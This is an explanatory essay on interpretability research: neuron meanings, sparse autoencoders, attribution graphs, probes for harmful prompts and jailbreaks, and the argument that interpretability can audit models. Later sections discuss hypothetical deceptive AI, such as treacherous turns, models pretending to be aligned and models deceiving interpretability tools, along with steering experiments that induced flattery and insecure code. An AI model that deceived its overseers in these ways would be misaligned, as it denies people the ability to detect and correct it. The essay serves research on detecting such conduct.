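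Cammarata has removed one of these differences by going back to GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that, with current AI tools, he finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 neurons sampled at random from the model's 307,200. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so it can't account for much of the gap. Some of the improvement surely comes from better tools, since an AI system can now run experiments on a neuron, while GPT-4 could only describe it from a few passages. It is impossible to say how much comes from the easier standard without scoring the new explanations by the old method.

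Cammarata says the 90% depends on how weak an activation has to be before it no longer counts, and on what counts as one thing. One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also seemed to respond to unrelated things, until he noticed that the next word in those passages was often "boat", which his tool had missed because it looked only at the text before each token. In the sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small. He had wanted to leave out an overall score, but kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

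### What neurons do when they are active

Separate research had reached a similar view of neurons before the essay appeared. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of a sparse autoencoder. Sparse here means that a few of them are enough to account for a given behaviour. The team used neurons directly to trace circuits from a model's output back to its input. Steinhardt, who had complained of opaque models in 2015, is one of the paper's four authors.

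Goodfire followed the essay on 10 November with a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. They described three ways neurons could have turned out to be a bad unit of study. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might be strongly active on too wide a range of inputs to describe briefly, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything.

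They began by setting the weakest activations to zero each time the model ran. Removing 92.2% of activations this way increased the model's error at predicting text by only 2.9%. So most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of its range, which are also the easiest to describe. But this error is an average, so it would barely change even if weak activations mattered a lot in one passage out of ten thousand.

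To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it on a given passage and which later ones use its output. They then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect on the model's behaviour. This is a better way to count a neuron's meanings than judging whether the passages look alike, because passages that look unrelated may have the same effect inside the network. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

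One example is a neuron that responds to Colorado and, more rarely, to tornadoes. The combination may be arbitrary, or it may come from recursive generalization, based on the shared ending "-ado" or on the fact that Colorado has tornadoes. Examining the trained neuron can't show which explanation is right.

AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and described it in ordinary language, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test. The word "Colorado" is enough to pick out a passage about Denver, and a description that left out tornadoes would score almost as well. A harder test would be to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from similar ones that don't, such as passages about Utah.

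Their simulation test is a stricter check on a description. Switching off a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. The researchers replaced the missing activations with ones that a model had guessed, token by token, from the description, and measured how much this improved the predictions. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, the guesses achieved 73% of the improvement that the best possible replacement would have. The descriptions don't capture the remaining 27%, even though neurons are easiest to understand in this range.

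A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is something like feature visualization for language, and it has a similar limit, because the text that activates a neuron most may not show what else the neuron responds to.

Cammarata and the four other people who wrote the companion study all work at Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, published a more independent test on 23 November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One of them did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked mainly at what a neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas most earlier work had looked at what activates it.

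Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of Meta's open models, illustrates the difference between what activates a neuron and how the neuron affects the output. It is active when a prompt asks about a well-known password-cracking program, and also when one asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem as unrelated as cats and cars, but the program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely as the next word. An automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

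Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to translate neurons' output vectors into words, and tested the translations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers, which addresses an earlier concern that each layer might use its own code. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

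The 1% figure is impressive, but it measures something narrower than whether neurons have one meaning. "John" is a single output that serves two unrelated topics, password cracking and the Bible. Grouping them makes sense for a model whose task is to predict the next word. But the neuron would be little help to a person who wanted to know when the model was processing text about password cracking, because it is just as active on text about the Bible.

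### A loose standard and an incomplete picture

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found Cammarata's essay interesting but thought it defined a single meaning too loosely. Several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him, and he did not think it significantly changed the big picture. His objection has force because "the Titanic, other voyages and steam engines" can be counted as one job or three, and the percentage depends on that choice. Cammarata more or less agrees about the number, but thinks why things share a neuron matters much more than how many of them there are. The Goodfire study supports him on that point, because its modes depend on measured effects and not on anyone's sense of which topics belong together.

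Nanda's other objection would stand even if the standard were perfect. He told Hindustan Times that researchers may be able to make sense of some of what a neuron does and still find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. The example is a joke, but the problem is real, because a network computes with combinations. Cammarata estimates that about 3% of poles are not understood. If those are scattered at random, a computation that runs through fifty poles would avoid all of them only 22% of the time (0.97⁵⁰). Cammarata expects each explained neuron to make its neighbours easier to explain, as in a crossword, so the 3% may shrink. But what remains could be the most unusual part of the network, which someone looking for hidden dangers would most want to understand.

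*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, mentions two harsher judgements. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict, because they may measure different things, just as someone can know nearly every word in a foreign legal code without understanding what it requires. Potts's remark was reasonable about an essay presented as a hypothesis, though the two November studies have since tested parts of it.

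Both of those studies relied on samples of text, and testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the choice of text may determine the result. One of the original reasons for mechanistic interpretability was to anticipate how models behave in untested situations. A description that works on ordinary documents may fail on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, or on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. testingthewaters suggests testing the neuron descriptions on such texts and checking whether they predict the model's behaviour any better than reading the prompt does. Earlier explanations of neurons changed with the dataset, which Shone and Dunlap list among the findings that first turned researchers away from neurons.

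### Telling the hypotheses apart

Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about several things researchers can measure. The clearest is whether a network trained again from different random starting weights develops the same mixtures of meanings. If superposition is right, the network packs unrelated things together wherever they fit, so the mixtures should differ between copies. One copy might combine cats with cars, another cats with trumpets. If recursive generalization is right, the meanings belong together and the same groupings should recur. Testing this on twenty copies of InceptionV1 would take little compute by current standards, and nobody would have to decide whether cats and cars are related.

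Saving copies of a network during training would also help, because researchers could see when a neuron acquires each meaning. Recursive generalization requires an intermediate step, as "diy" was between "iy" and "do it yourself". If a second meaning appeared at full strength without an intermediate step, that would be evidence for superposition. It would also be evidence if the two meanings rarely occurred in the same text or image, because such meanings can share a neuron with the least interference.

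The toy model also predicts a characteristic mistake. When A and C were active together, both disappeared and B, which was absent, showed up faintly. If a real network stores features this way, researchers should be able to activate two harmless features and see a specific third one appear. Later neurons should also have weights that recover a feature from its scattered pieces. Cammarata looked for such weights in the circuit with the car and the dogs and did not find them. Failing to find them in many circuits would be much stronger evidence against superposition than this one failure.

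Each of these experiments needs a comparison with random directions, meaning arbitrary mixtures of a layer's neurons. A capable AI system can probably invent a plausible common theme for almost any set of passages. If its descriptions of random directions predicted activations as well as its descriptions of neurons did, the results would show only that the system is good at inventing themes, not that neurons are special. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines, and later studies of other models should do the same.

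Both hypotheses could also be right about different parts of a model. The early layers of language models, where *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reported superposition, are a natural place to look for arbitrary mixtures, and Cammarata allows that there may be a few exceptions. Even if every neuron were perfectly clean, there would still be superposition in the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has more neurons than the stream has entries, so the neurons' output vectors cannot all be at right angles. Some must overlap, and every later layer reads from their sum.

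## Sparse dictionaries and the features they extract

Even if every neuron has one clear function, the residual stream adds the outputs of many neurons together, so its individual entries mean little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on a finished model's activations, without changing the model, to separate these sums. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the sparse dictionary. SAEs have found features that nobody was looking for, but much simpler methods have mostly been better at detecting things a developer can already name.

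### How the penalty chooses an explanation

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes a list of activations x and computes one number, or code, for each direction in the dictionary. ReLU keeps the codes from being negative:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

The decoder multiplies each direction d by its code and adds up the results, along with a bias:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

Training adjusts both halves so that x̂ resembles x and most codes are zero. The loss adds the squared error to a sparsity penalty:

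loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here λ is the penalty on each unit of code. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise doubling every direction and halving every code would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Without the penalty, the codes would mean very little. A dictionary usually has far more directions than x has entries, so many different sets of codes rebuild the same x. Suppose x has two entries and the dictionary has three directions, spaced 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). With no bias and λ = 0.1, these are three ways to rebuild the input (1, 0):

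| Codes | Rebuilt input | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (2, 1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.95, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0) | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.0975 |

The codes (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both rebuild the input exactly, because d₂ and d₃ add up to (−1, 0) and cancel the extra d₁ in the second code. The first code treats the input as a single feature, while the second treats it as three features that largely cancel out. The penalty favours the first. It also makes an SAE of this kind tend to underestimate the strength of the features it finds, since the loss is lowest when the feature's value is slightly below 1, as the last row shows.

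The encoder has to find good codes in a single step. If it multiplies the input by the same three directions, it gets 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for (1, 0), and ReLU turns these into the correct codes. But if the first two features are both fully present, the input is (0.5, 0.87) and the encoder outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). Stronger methods search for the best codes. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose the weaker encoder partly because it works much like one of the model's own MLP layers. They worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot read.

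### Small models in 2023

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, mostly on the residual stream. They scored the features with the method OpenAI had used on GPT-2 XL's neurons, which relies on explanations written by GPT-4. For comparison, they also scored the residual stream's individual entries, random directions, and directions found by two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis.

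In the early layers, the SAE features scored far higher than anything else. By layer 4 they were level with independent component analysis, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. Scores also varied widely between features. Among the first five features in layer 1, a feature for the letter W scored 0.55, while one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so the description was useless. Cunningham and colleagues suspected that features in late layers are easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 never saw. That is plausible given the neuron that later turned out to promote the word "John" in two unrelated contexts.

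They also tested whether the features affect the model's behaviour. The model read a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to the store and Alice gives a snack to someone, and then the same sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob. The researchers copied a few features' codes from the second run into the first and measured how far the model's predictions moved towards Vanessa. They needed to copy fewer SAE features than principal components to get the same effect.

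Bricken and colleagues had first tried to avoid dictionaries by training models in which very few neurons could be active at once. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next word in four equally common contexts, each with a different correct answer. If the neuron is on for only one context, the model predicts that word correctly and splits its probability equally among three words in the other contexts, for an average cross-entropy loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two contexts, the model always splits its probability equally between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even if the two contexts have nothing in common. This is a third way for a neuron to acquire several meanings, besides superposition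 and recursive generalization.

They turned instead to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of its neurons' activations. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the researchers mainly studied one with 4,096.

One of its features responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, and the closest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers switched the feature off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, because the SAE was trained only on the activations, without information about their effect on the output.

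One of the researchers then scored features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 14, the median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0. More recent work with better tools suggests that the neurons should have scored higher, but the researcher used the same tools for both, so features were easier to interpret with what was available in 2023.

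An SAE's features might only reflect patterns in the text the model reads. To check, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. This second SAE found many features for single tokens and others they couldn't interpret, so the richer features seem to depend on what the original model had learned.

Measuring how much of the layer the dictionary explained was harder. When the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the layer's benefit to its predictions. With their largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advised readers to take these figures "with a significant grain of salt", because many rare features can be missing without much effect on the average. They thought a better test would replace the activations with ones predicted from the written explanations,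 but estimated that running it for 100,000 features on a single 4,096-token passage would cost at least $12,500. Goodfire's 2026 study of neurons used a test of this kind.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

It was not yet clear whether the method would work on a model that people used. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then offering to the public. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

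The most famous feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activates on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic briefly put a similarly modified version of Claude online as Golden Gate Claude. When users asked it how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

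The researchers had labelled the feature based on text that activates it, and the label correctly predicted what would happen when they forced the feature on elsewhere. But they set it to ten times its maximum activation, which is far outside its normal range. The experiment shows that the feature has to do with the bridge, but it reveals much less about how Claude uses the feature in an ordinary conversation.

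One feature responds to errors in code, such as division by zero or a misspelled variable name in Python, C or Scheme. It does not respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Forcing the feature on made Claude report an error in a correct program. When the feature was forced strongly negative, Claude gave the answer that a faulty program would have produced without its bug, and for one prompt it rewrote the code correctly.

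Templeton and colleagues also found features for intermediate steps. They asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which requires getting from Bryant to Los Angeles, then to California and Sacramento. Features for the Lakers and for California contributed to the answer but ranked only 70th and 97th by activity on the prompt. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most. The most active features can therefore be a poor guide to what a model is doing. Ranking the features by attribution found eight of the ten. The researchers admitted that they had picked a favourable example.

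Some features were clearly related to safety, including those for insecure code, flattery, manipulation, biding one's time, and what the researchers labelled "treacherous turns". Holding the flattery feature at five times its maximum made Claude call a user an unmatched genius for supposedly inventing the phrase "stop and smell the roses". With the insecure code feature forced on, Claude wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security hole.

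Templeton and colleagues cautioned that finding a representation of lying in a model doesn't show that the model lies. A model needs some representation of lying to understand a novel. They also wrote that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly were.

The dictionary was also far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The largest dictionary had 34 million features, but only about 12 million were live, since the other 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. A dictionary is therefore especially likely to miss a dangerous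 behaviour that seldom occurs in ordinary text.

Other laboratories followed quickly. In June 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. They dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest codes for each token, which avoids the underestimates in the last row of the table above. That summer Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and in late 2025 it released a successor for Gemma 3. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind found that rules like OpenAI's limit how many features are active on average but still let a few be active on a large share of all tokens, and those features often make no sense. An extra penalty on very frequent features removed most of them and reduced accuracy only slightly.

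Image networks gave researchers a rare chance to check a dictionary against a family of features they already knew well. Liv Gorton's SAE passed this check in 2024 by finding curve detectors that were missing from the known family in InceptionV1.

### Attribution graphs and a planned rhyme

A dictionary for one layer lists the features active there but doesn't show how they arose. In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* and its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which presented a way to join features into circuits again.

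They used a relative of the SAE called a transcoder. An SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, while a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Swapping the MLP layers for transcoders produces a replacement model, which computes with sparse features where the original used neurons. In the Anthropic version, a feature in one layer can contribute to the output of every later layer.

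The replacement model makes mistakes. For each prompt the researchers therefore add correction terms that make up the difference, and they also copy the original model's attention patterns. With the patterns fixed, the input to any feature t is a plain sum over earlier features s:

input to t = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ + corrections + bias

Here aₛ is the earlier feature's activation and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.6 contributes 1.2. In an attribution graph, each contribution is an arrow, and the arrows lead from the words of the prompt through the features to the next word. The full graph is too large to read, so researchers remove weak arrows and group similar features by hand.

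In their best-known example, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending with "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending with "rabbit". Although Haiku produces one word at a time, the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the end of the first line, before it had written any of the second. These features influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead, and when they inserted "green", it ended the line with "green".

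The researchers made these changes in the original model, so the evidence for planning doesn't depend on the replacement model being accurate. However, they said the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even a good graph shows only part of the mechanism for one prompt.

The method also copies the attention patterns without explaining them. When an induction head continues "Marta" with "Okafor", the interesting part is how the head finds the right place in the text. A graph of that prompt would show a contribution from "Okafor" but not why the head attended to it.

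### A comparison with linear probes

None of this shows whether SAEs are better than the alternatives. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported an attempt to test this on a task unrelated to interpretability, detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful.

The standard tool for such a task is a linear probe. It is a single direction w in the model's activations, which researchers fit to examples that they have labelled as harmful or harmless:

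score = w · x + b

A high score means the prompt is probably harmful. An SAE learns its directions without labels, so an SAE-based probe can only use directions already in the dictionary. This looked like a possible advantage because an ordinary probe trained on thousands of examples can pick up accidental differences between harmful and harmless prompts, whereas a few features with clear meanings might capture only the relevant differences and work better on new kinds of prompt.

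Smith and colleagues trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts to one of the Gemma 2 models. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. They also included harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as one that quoted a dangerous request and asked only how many words it contained. The final test used datasets and jailbreaks not used in training. The researchers scored each probe on how reliably it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

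The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature couldn't separate even the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap.

They then fitted a linear probe to the SAE's rebuilt activations. On unfamiliar prompts, it scored 0.048 lower than the probe fitted to the original activations. The SAE had lost some of the information about harmful intent, so at least part of the problem was in the dictionary, and no way of combining its features would fix that part. Smith and colleagues weren't sure what caused the rest. "Harmful intent" may not be one of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary might represent it only as an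 awkward combination of features.

Other groups got similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two kinds of probe on a wide range of datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, SAE probes won only rarely in that study, when many of the labels were wrong or possibly when there were few examples. They add that Apollo Research found the same for detecting deception, while researchers at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAEs in spotting attempts to misuse biology. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni's team say they had wanted SAEs to win, but repeatedly got promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough method to compare them with.

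This is a reason for caution about the earlier literature, much of which compared SAE features with neurons or random directions rather than with the best simple method for the task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists three earlier cases in which SAEs helped, such as removing bias from a classifier, but each was a detailed study of one example, and the comparisons varied in rigour. After these results, Smith and colleagues made basic SAE research a lower priority. They thought the field had probably invested too much in it, though they expected SAEs to remain useful for some things.

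### Features that depend on the dictionary

A deeper worry is that the features may reflect the dictionary more than the model. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven narrower ones in the largest, a pattern they call feature splitting. This needn't be a fault, since dictionaries can describe a model at different levels of detail, but it means that a model may have no definite number of features.

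Feature absorption is harder to excuse, because the sparsity penalty can cause it even when the SAE reconstructs every input perfectly. Suppose a model has two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for words that start with S and one for "snake". A faithful dictionary would contain both, and the word "snake" would need two codes of 1, for a total of 2. If the dictionary instead contained the S direction and the diagonal between the two, "snake" would need only one code of √2, or about 1.41, and other S words would still need a code of 1. The penalty therefore favours the second dictionary, even though its feature for words starting with S does not activate on "snake".

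Someone who looked at the texts that activate this feature would see only S words and have no reason to doubt the label. Similarly, a deception feature that a developer uses as an alarm might respond to most kinds of deception but miss one that has its own feature. Smith and colleagues mention a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, that seems to have reduced absorption substantially.

Training the same SAE twice can also produce different features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B but from different random starting weights, shared only about 30% of their features. In earlier, more encouraging work, Bricken and colleagues matched each feature with the most similar one from a second, separately trained transformer and found a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. However,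 they used one-layer models and a small dictionary, and two features with a correlation of 0.72 can still respond to rather different things.

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so researchers sometimes test SAEs on artificial data whose features they know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features in such data, although they accounted for about 71% of its variation. Templeton and colleagues reported that their SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variation in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. Artificial data may be harder to decompose than a real model's activations, or just different, so the 7–9% figure doesn't imply that fewer than a tenth of Claude's features are genuine. But it does show that reconstructing activations well is very weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

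### Curves made of straight lines

All of these methods assume that a feature is a direction and that its strength is how far the activations extend along it. Some concepts don't fit this assumption. For example, Llama 3.1 8B represents numbers on circles, and Goodfire's *Neural Geometry* (2026) describes a part of the model that uses those circles to add. Researchers call a curved shape like this a manifold.

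An SAE can still rebuild a circle. If the radius is 1, four directions, pointing right, up, left and down, are enough to reach every point, but a point halfway between two of them needs two codes of about 0.71, for a total of 1.41. With eight evenly spaced directions, the worst point needs two codes of about 0.54, for a total of 1.08. If every point had its own direction, the total would always be 1. The sparsity penalty therefore pushes the SAE to cut the circle into as many pieces as the dictionary has room for. Some feature splitting may be a larger dictionary cutting the same curve into smaller pieces.

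Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post from May 2026, names the possible outcomes. In "compact capture", a few directions serve as coordinates for the whole shape. In "shattering", each point has its own feature. SAEs trained on real networks fell in between, in what the post calls "dilution", where each feature covers a region and the regions partly overlap. In the post's temperature example, one feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Both labels are correct, but neither shows that the model has arranged temperatures along a single curve.

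The research paper behind the post, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), shows that an SAE can satisfy its sparsity constraint and reconstruct the activations well while splitting a manifold into pieces like these, so the usual measures of quality would not reveal the problem. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that every SAE design assumes something about how a model represents concepts, and that this assumption determines which concepts the SAE can detect. A different penalty would only change which features the SAE misses or distorts.

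Goodfire's researchers still use the SAE, but instead of interpreting its features one at a time, they group features whose activity is statistically related and examine the shape that each group spans. In Llama 3.1 8B, this method revealed manifolds that they had not known to look for. They doubt that it is the most efficient way to find manifolds and are working on designs that look for them directly.

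### Finding what nobody thought to label

Linear probes are limited because someone must already know what to look for and have examples of it. The best argument for SAEs is that they require neither, so they can help in an audit, where the most worrying faults are the ones nobody has suspected.

Bricken and colleagues found three features for Base64 strings in their dictionary. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. The strings that activated it decoded to ordinary text, while those that activated the other two decoded to nothing readable. The one-layer model had learned to distinguish encoded text from other encoded data. Nobody would have trained a probe for this distinction, because nobody had imagined that such a weak model could make it.

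Smith and colleagues had a similar experience in the same project that made them doubt SAEs. They noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. The harmful set contained only instructions, while the harmless set included questions, so a probe could have scored well by checking for questions. They corrected the data before training the final probes, so an SAE contributed to the linear probe's excellent score.

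Kantamneni and colleagues have a good reply to this. They found faults in datasets just as well by searching ordinary text for the passages a linear probe scores most highly, and reading them. Smith and colleagues think this method would probably have worked for them too. But it requires a probe, so it can expose a fault in a question someone has already asked, but wouldn't have led anyone to the encoded text.

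Discovery also takes a lot of effort. At one minute per feature, one person would need about a hundred working years to read through the 12 million live features of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found most of their safety features by searching for concepts they already had in mind, writing prompts about deception or power and seeing which features activated. AI systems can now write the descriptions, but someone still has to decide which of several million descriptions are alarming, and absorption can make a description wrong with no visible sign. A fair test would be to give two teams a model with a fault that neither knows about, let only one team use a dictionary, and see which finds the fault first.

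## The argument for building alignment strategy on interpretability

Olah's team at OpenAI was already playing a game of this kind in 2019, though without the second team. One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague then had to work out what had changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the network's mistakes. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, described this "auditing game" in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), his interpretation of long conversations with Olah. Olah hoped people who could reliably win the game would also catch problems that nobody had planted.

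Olah saw four uses for interpretability in making advanced AI safe. He put auditing first because if developers find that a finished network has learned something dangerous, they can discard it before release and train another. Second, he wanted developers to design models by understanding why they work, instead of trying techniques until one scores well. Third, developers could give a model feedback on how it reached an answer, as a teacher does when students show their work. The fourth use, which he thought unlikely to be competitive, was to avoid building AI agents. Developers would instead train a model only to predict, then study its internals to learn what it had discovered about the world.

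Later safety plans rely mostly on auditing, and the case for it depends on four premises:

1. Some dangerous properties of a model, above all deception, may not show in its behaviour.
2. These properties leave traces in the network's internals.
3. People can learn to read the traces in time.
4. What they read will change what developers do.

Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* comes closest to stating all four premises. If each premise has a 75% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four are true is only about 32% (0.75⁴). But partial success in interpretability would still be useful. Amodei stresses that every advance makes it somewhat easier to diagnose a model's problems.

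### Good behaviour as weak evidence

In his 2021 text for Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, Olah divided safety failures into known and unknown ones. Known problems are those that someone can easily anticipate or see in the model's behaviour. Testing can catch them, and human feedback can probably fix them. Olah saw no comparable remedy for problems that nobody thinks to test for. Even an anticipated problem may remain if the model behaves well on inputs like those in its training and badly on others. His extreme case was the "treacherous turn", in which a model deliberately behaves well during training and pursues other goals afterwards. He took the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had pointed out that an unfriendly AI in a test environment has as much reason to behave well as a friendly one.

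Ordinary software also has faults that nobody anticipates, but programmers can find many of them by reading the code. Olah wanted auditors to be able to do the same with networks. As evidence that this might work, he cited a study of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions. The study found neurons for religion, pregnancy, disability and mental health, among other things. One neuron for LGBT topics made the phrase "I feel accepted" more likely, and one for Asian culture did the same for "I feel pressured". Research on bias had mostly been about race and gender, so reading the network turned up concerns that few people were testing for. The example is modest, though, because an ordinary test would have found the same associations once somebody thought to run it.

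Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) focuses on deception. If the company's training methods work as intended, its models should pass even very hard tests, including "honeypots", which tempt a model to misbehave when it seems safe to do so. Passing could mean that alignment was easy, or that the model was only pretending to be aligned, which would be one of the worst possible situations. Anthropic considered telling the two apart "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability", so it made what it called "a big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability.

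Olah's claim in 2019 was more limited. According to Hubinger, he expected audits to help with ordinary failures, such as a model that has learned a poor substitute for the intended goal, as long as the model was not trying to deceive the tools. Within four years, the possibility that a model would try to deceive them had become the main reason for the research.

Amodei compared a behavioural test for deceit to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. He acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in natural conditions. The known cases came from experiments that had guided the models' training in a somewhat artificial way. He thought the evidence was missing partly because nobody could observe a model thinking deceitful or power-seeking thoughts. That may be right, but someone who thinks the risk is small has a simpler explanation,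 which is that models rarely or never behave this way in natural conditions.

Behaviour also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, doubts that a model of roughly human ability could plan anything catastrophic in a single pass through its layers. It would have to write its reasoning down, and an overseer could read that far more easily than activations. Fabien Roger, who formulated this hypothesis, gave it a 20% chance of being true, while Segerie gave it about 60%. Segerie also predicted that if DeepMind ever announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, it would probably have done so mainly through ordinary prompting.

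Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued along similar lines in 2025. He had once believed that only interpretability could make powerful systems reliably safe, but came to think that people who argued this were holding behavioural tests to a stricter standard than their own tools. Besides simply asking the model, behavioural testers can edit its written reasoning so that it seems to have concluded that nobody is testing it, or question many copies that cannot coordinate their answers and look for contradictions.

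However, a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the computation that produced its answer, and Segerie himself calls for more research on this. Better behavioural tests would leave fewer dangerous properties hidden, but nobody can be sure that they would reveal them all. The premise that such properties may not show in behaviour therefore still holds, but these objections do refute the stronger claim that interpretability is the only way to find deception.

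### Traces in the weights

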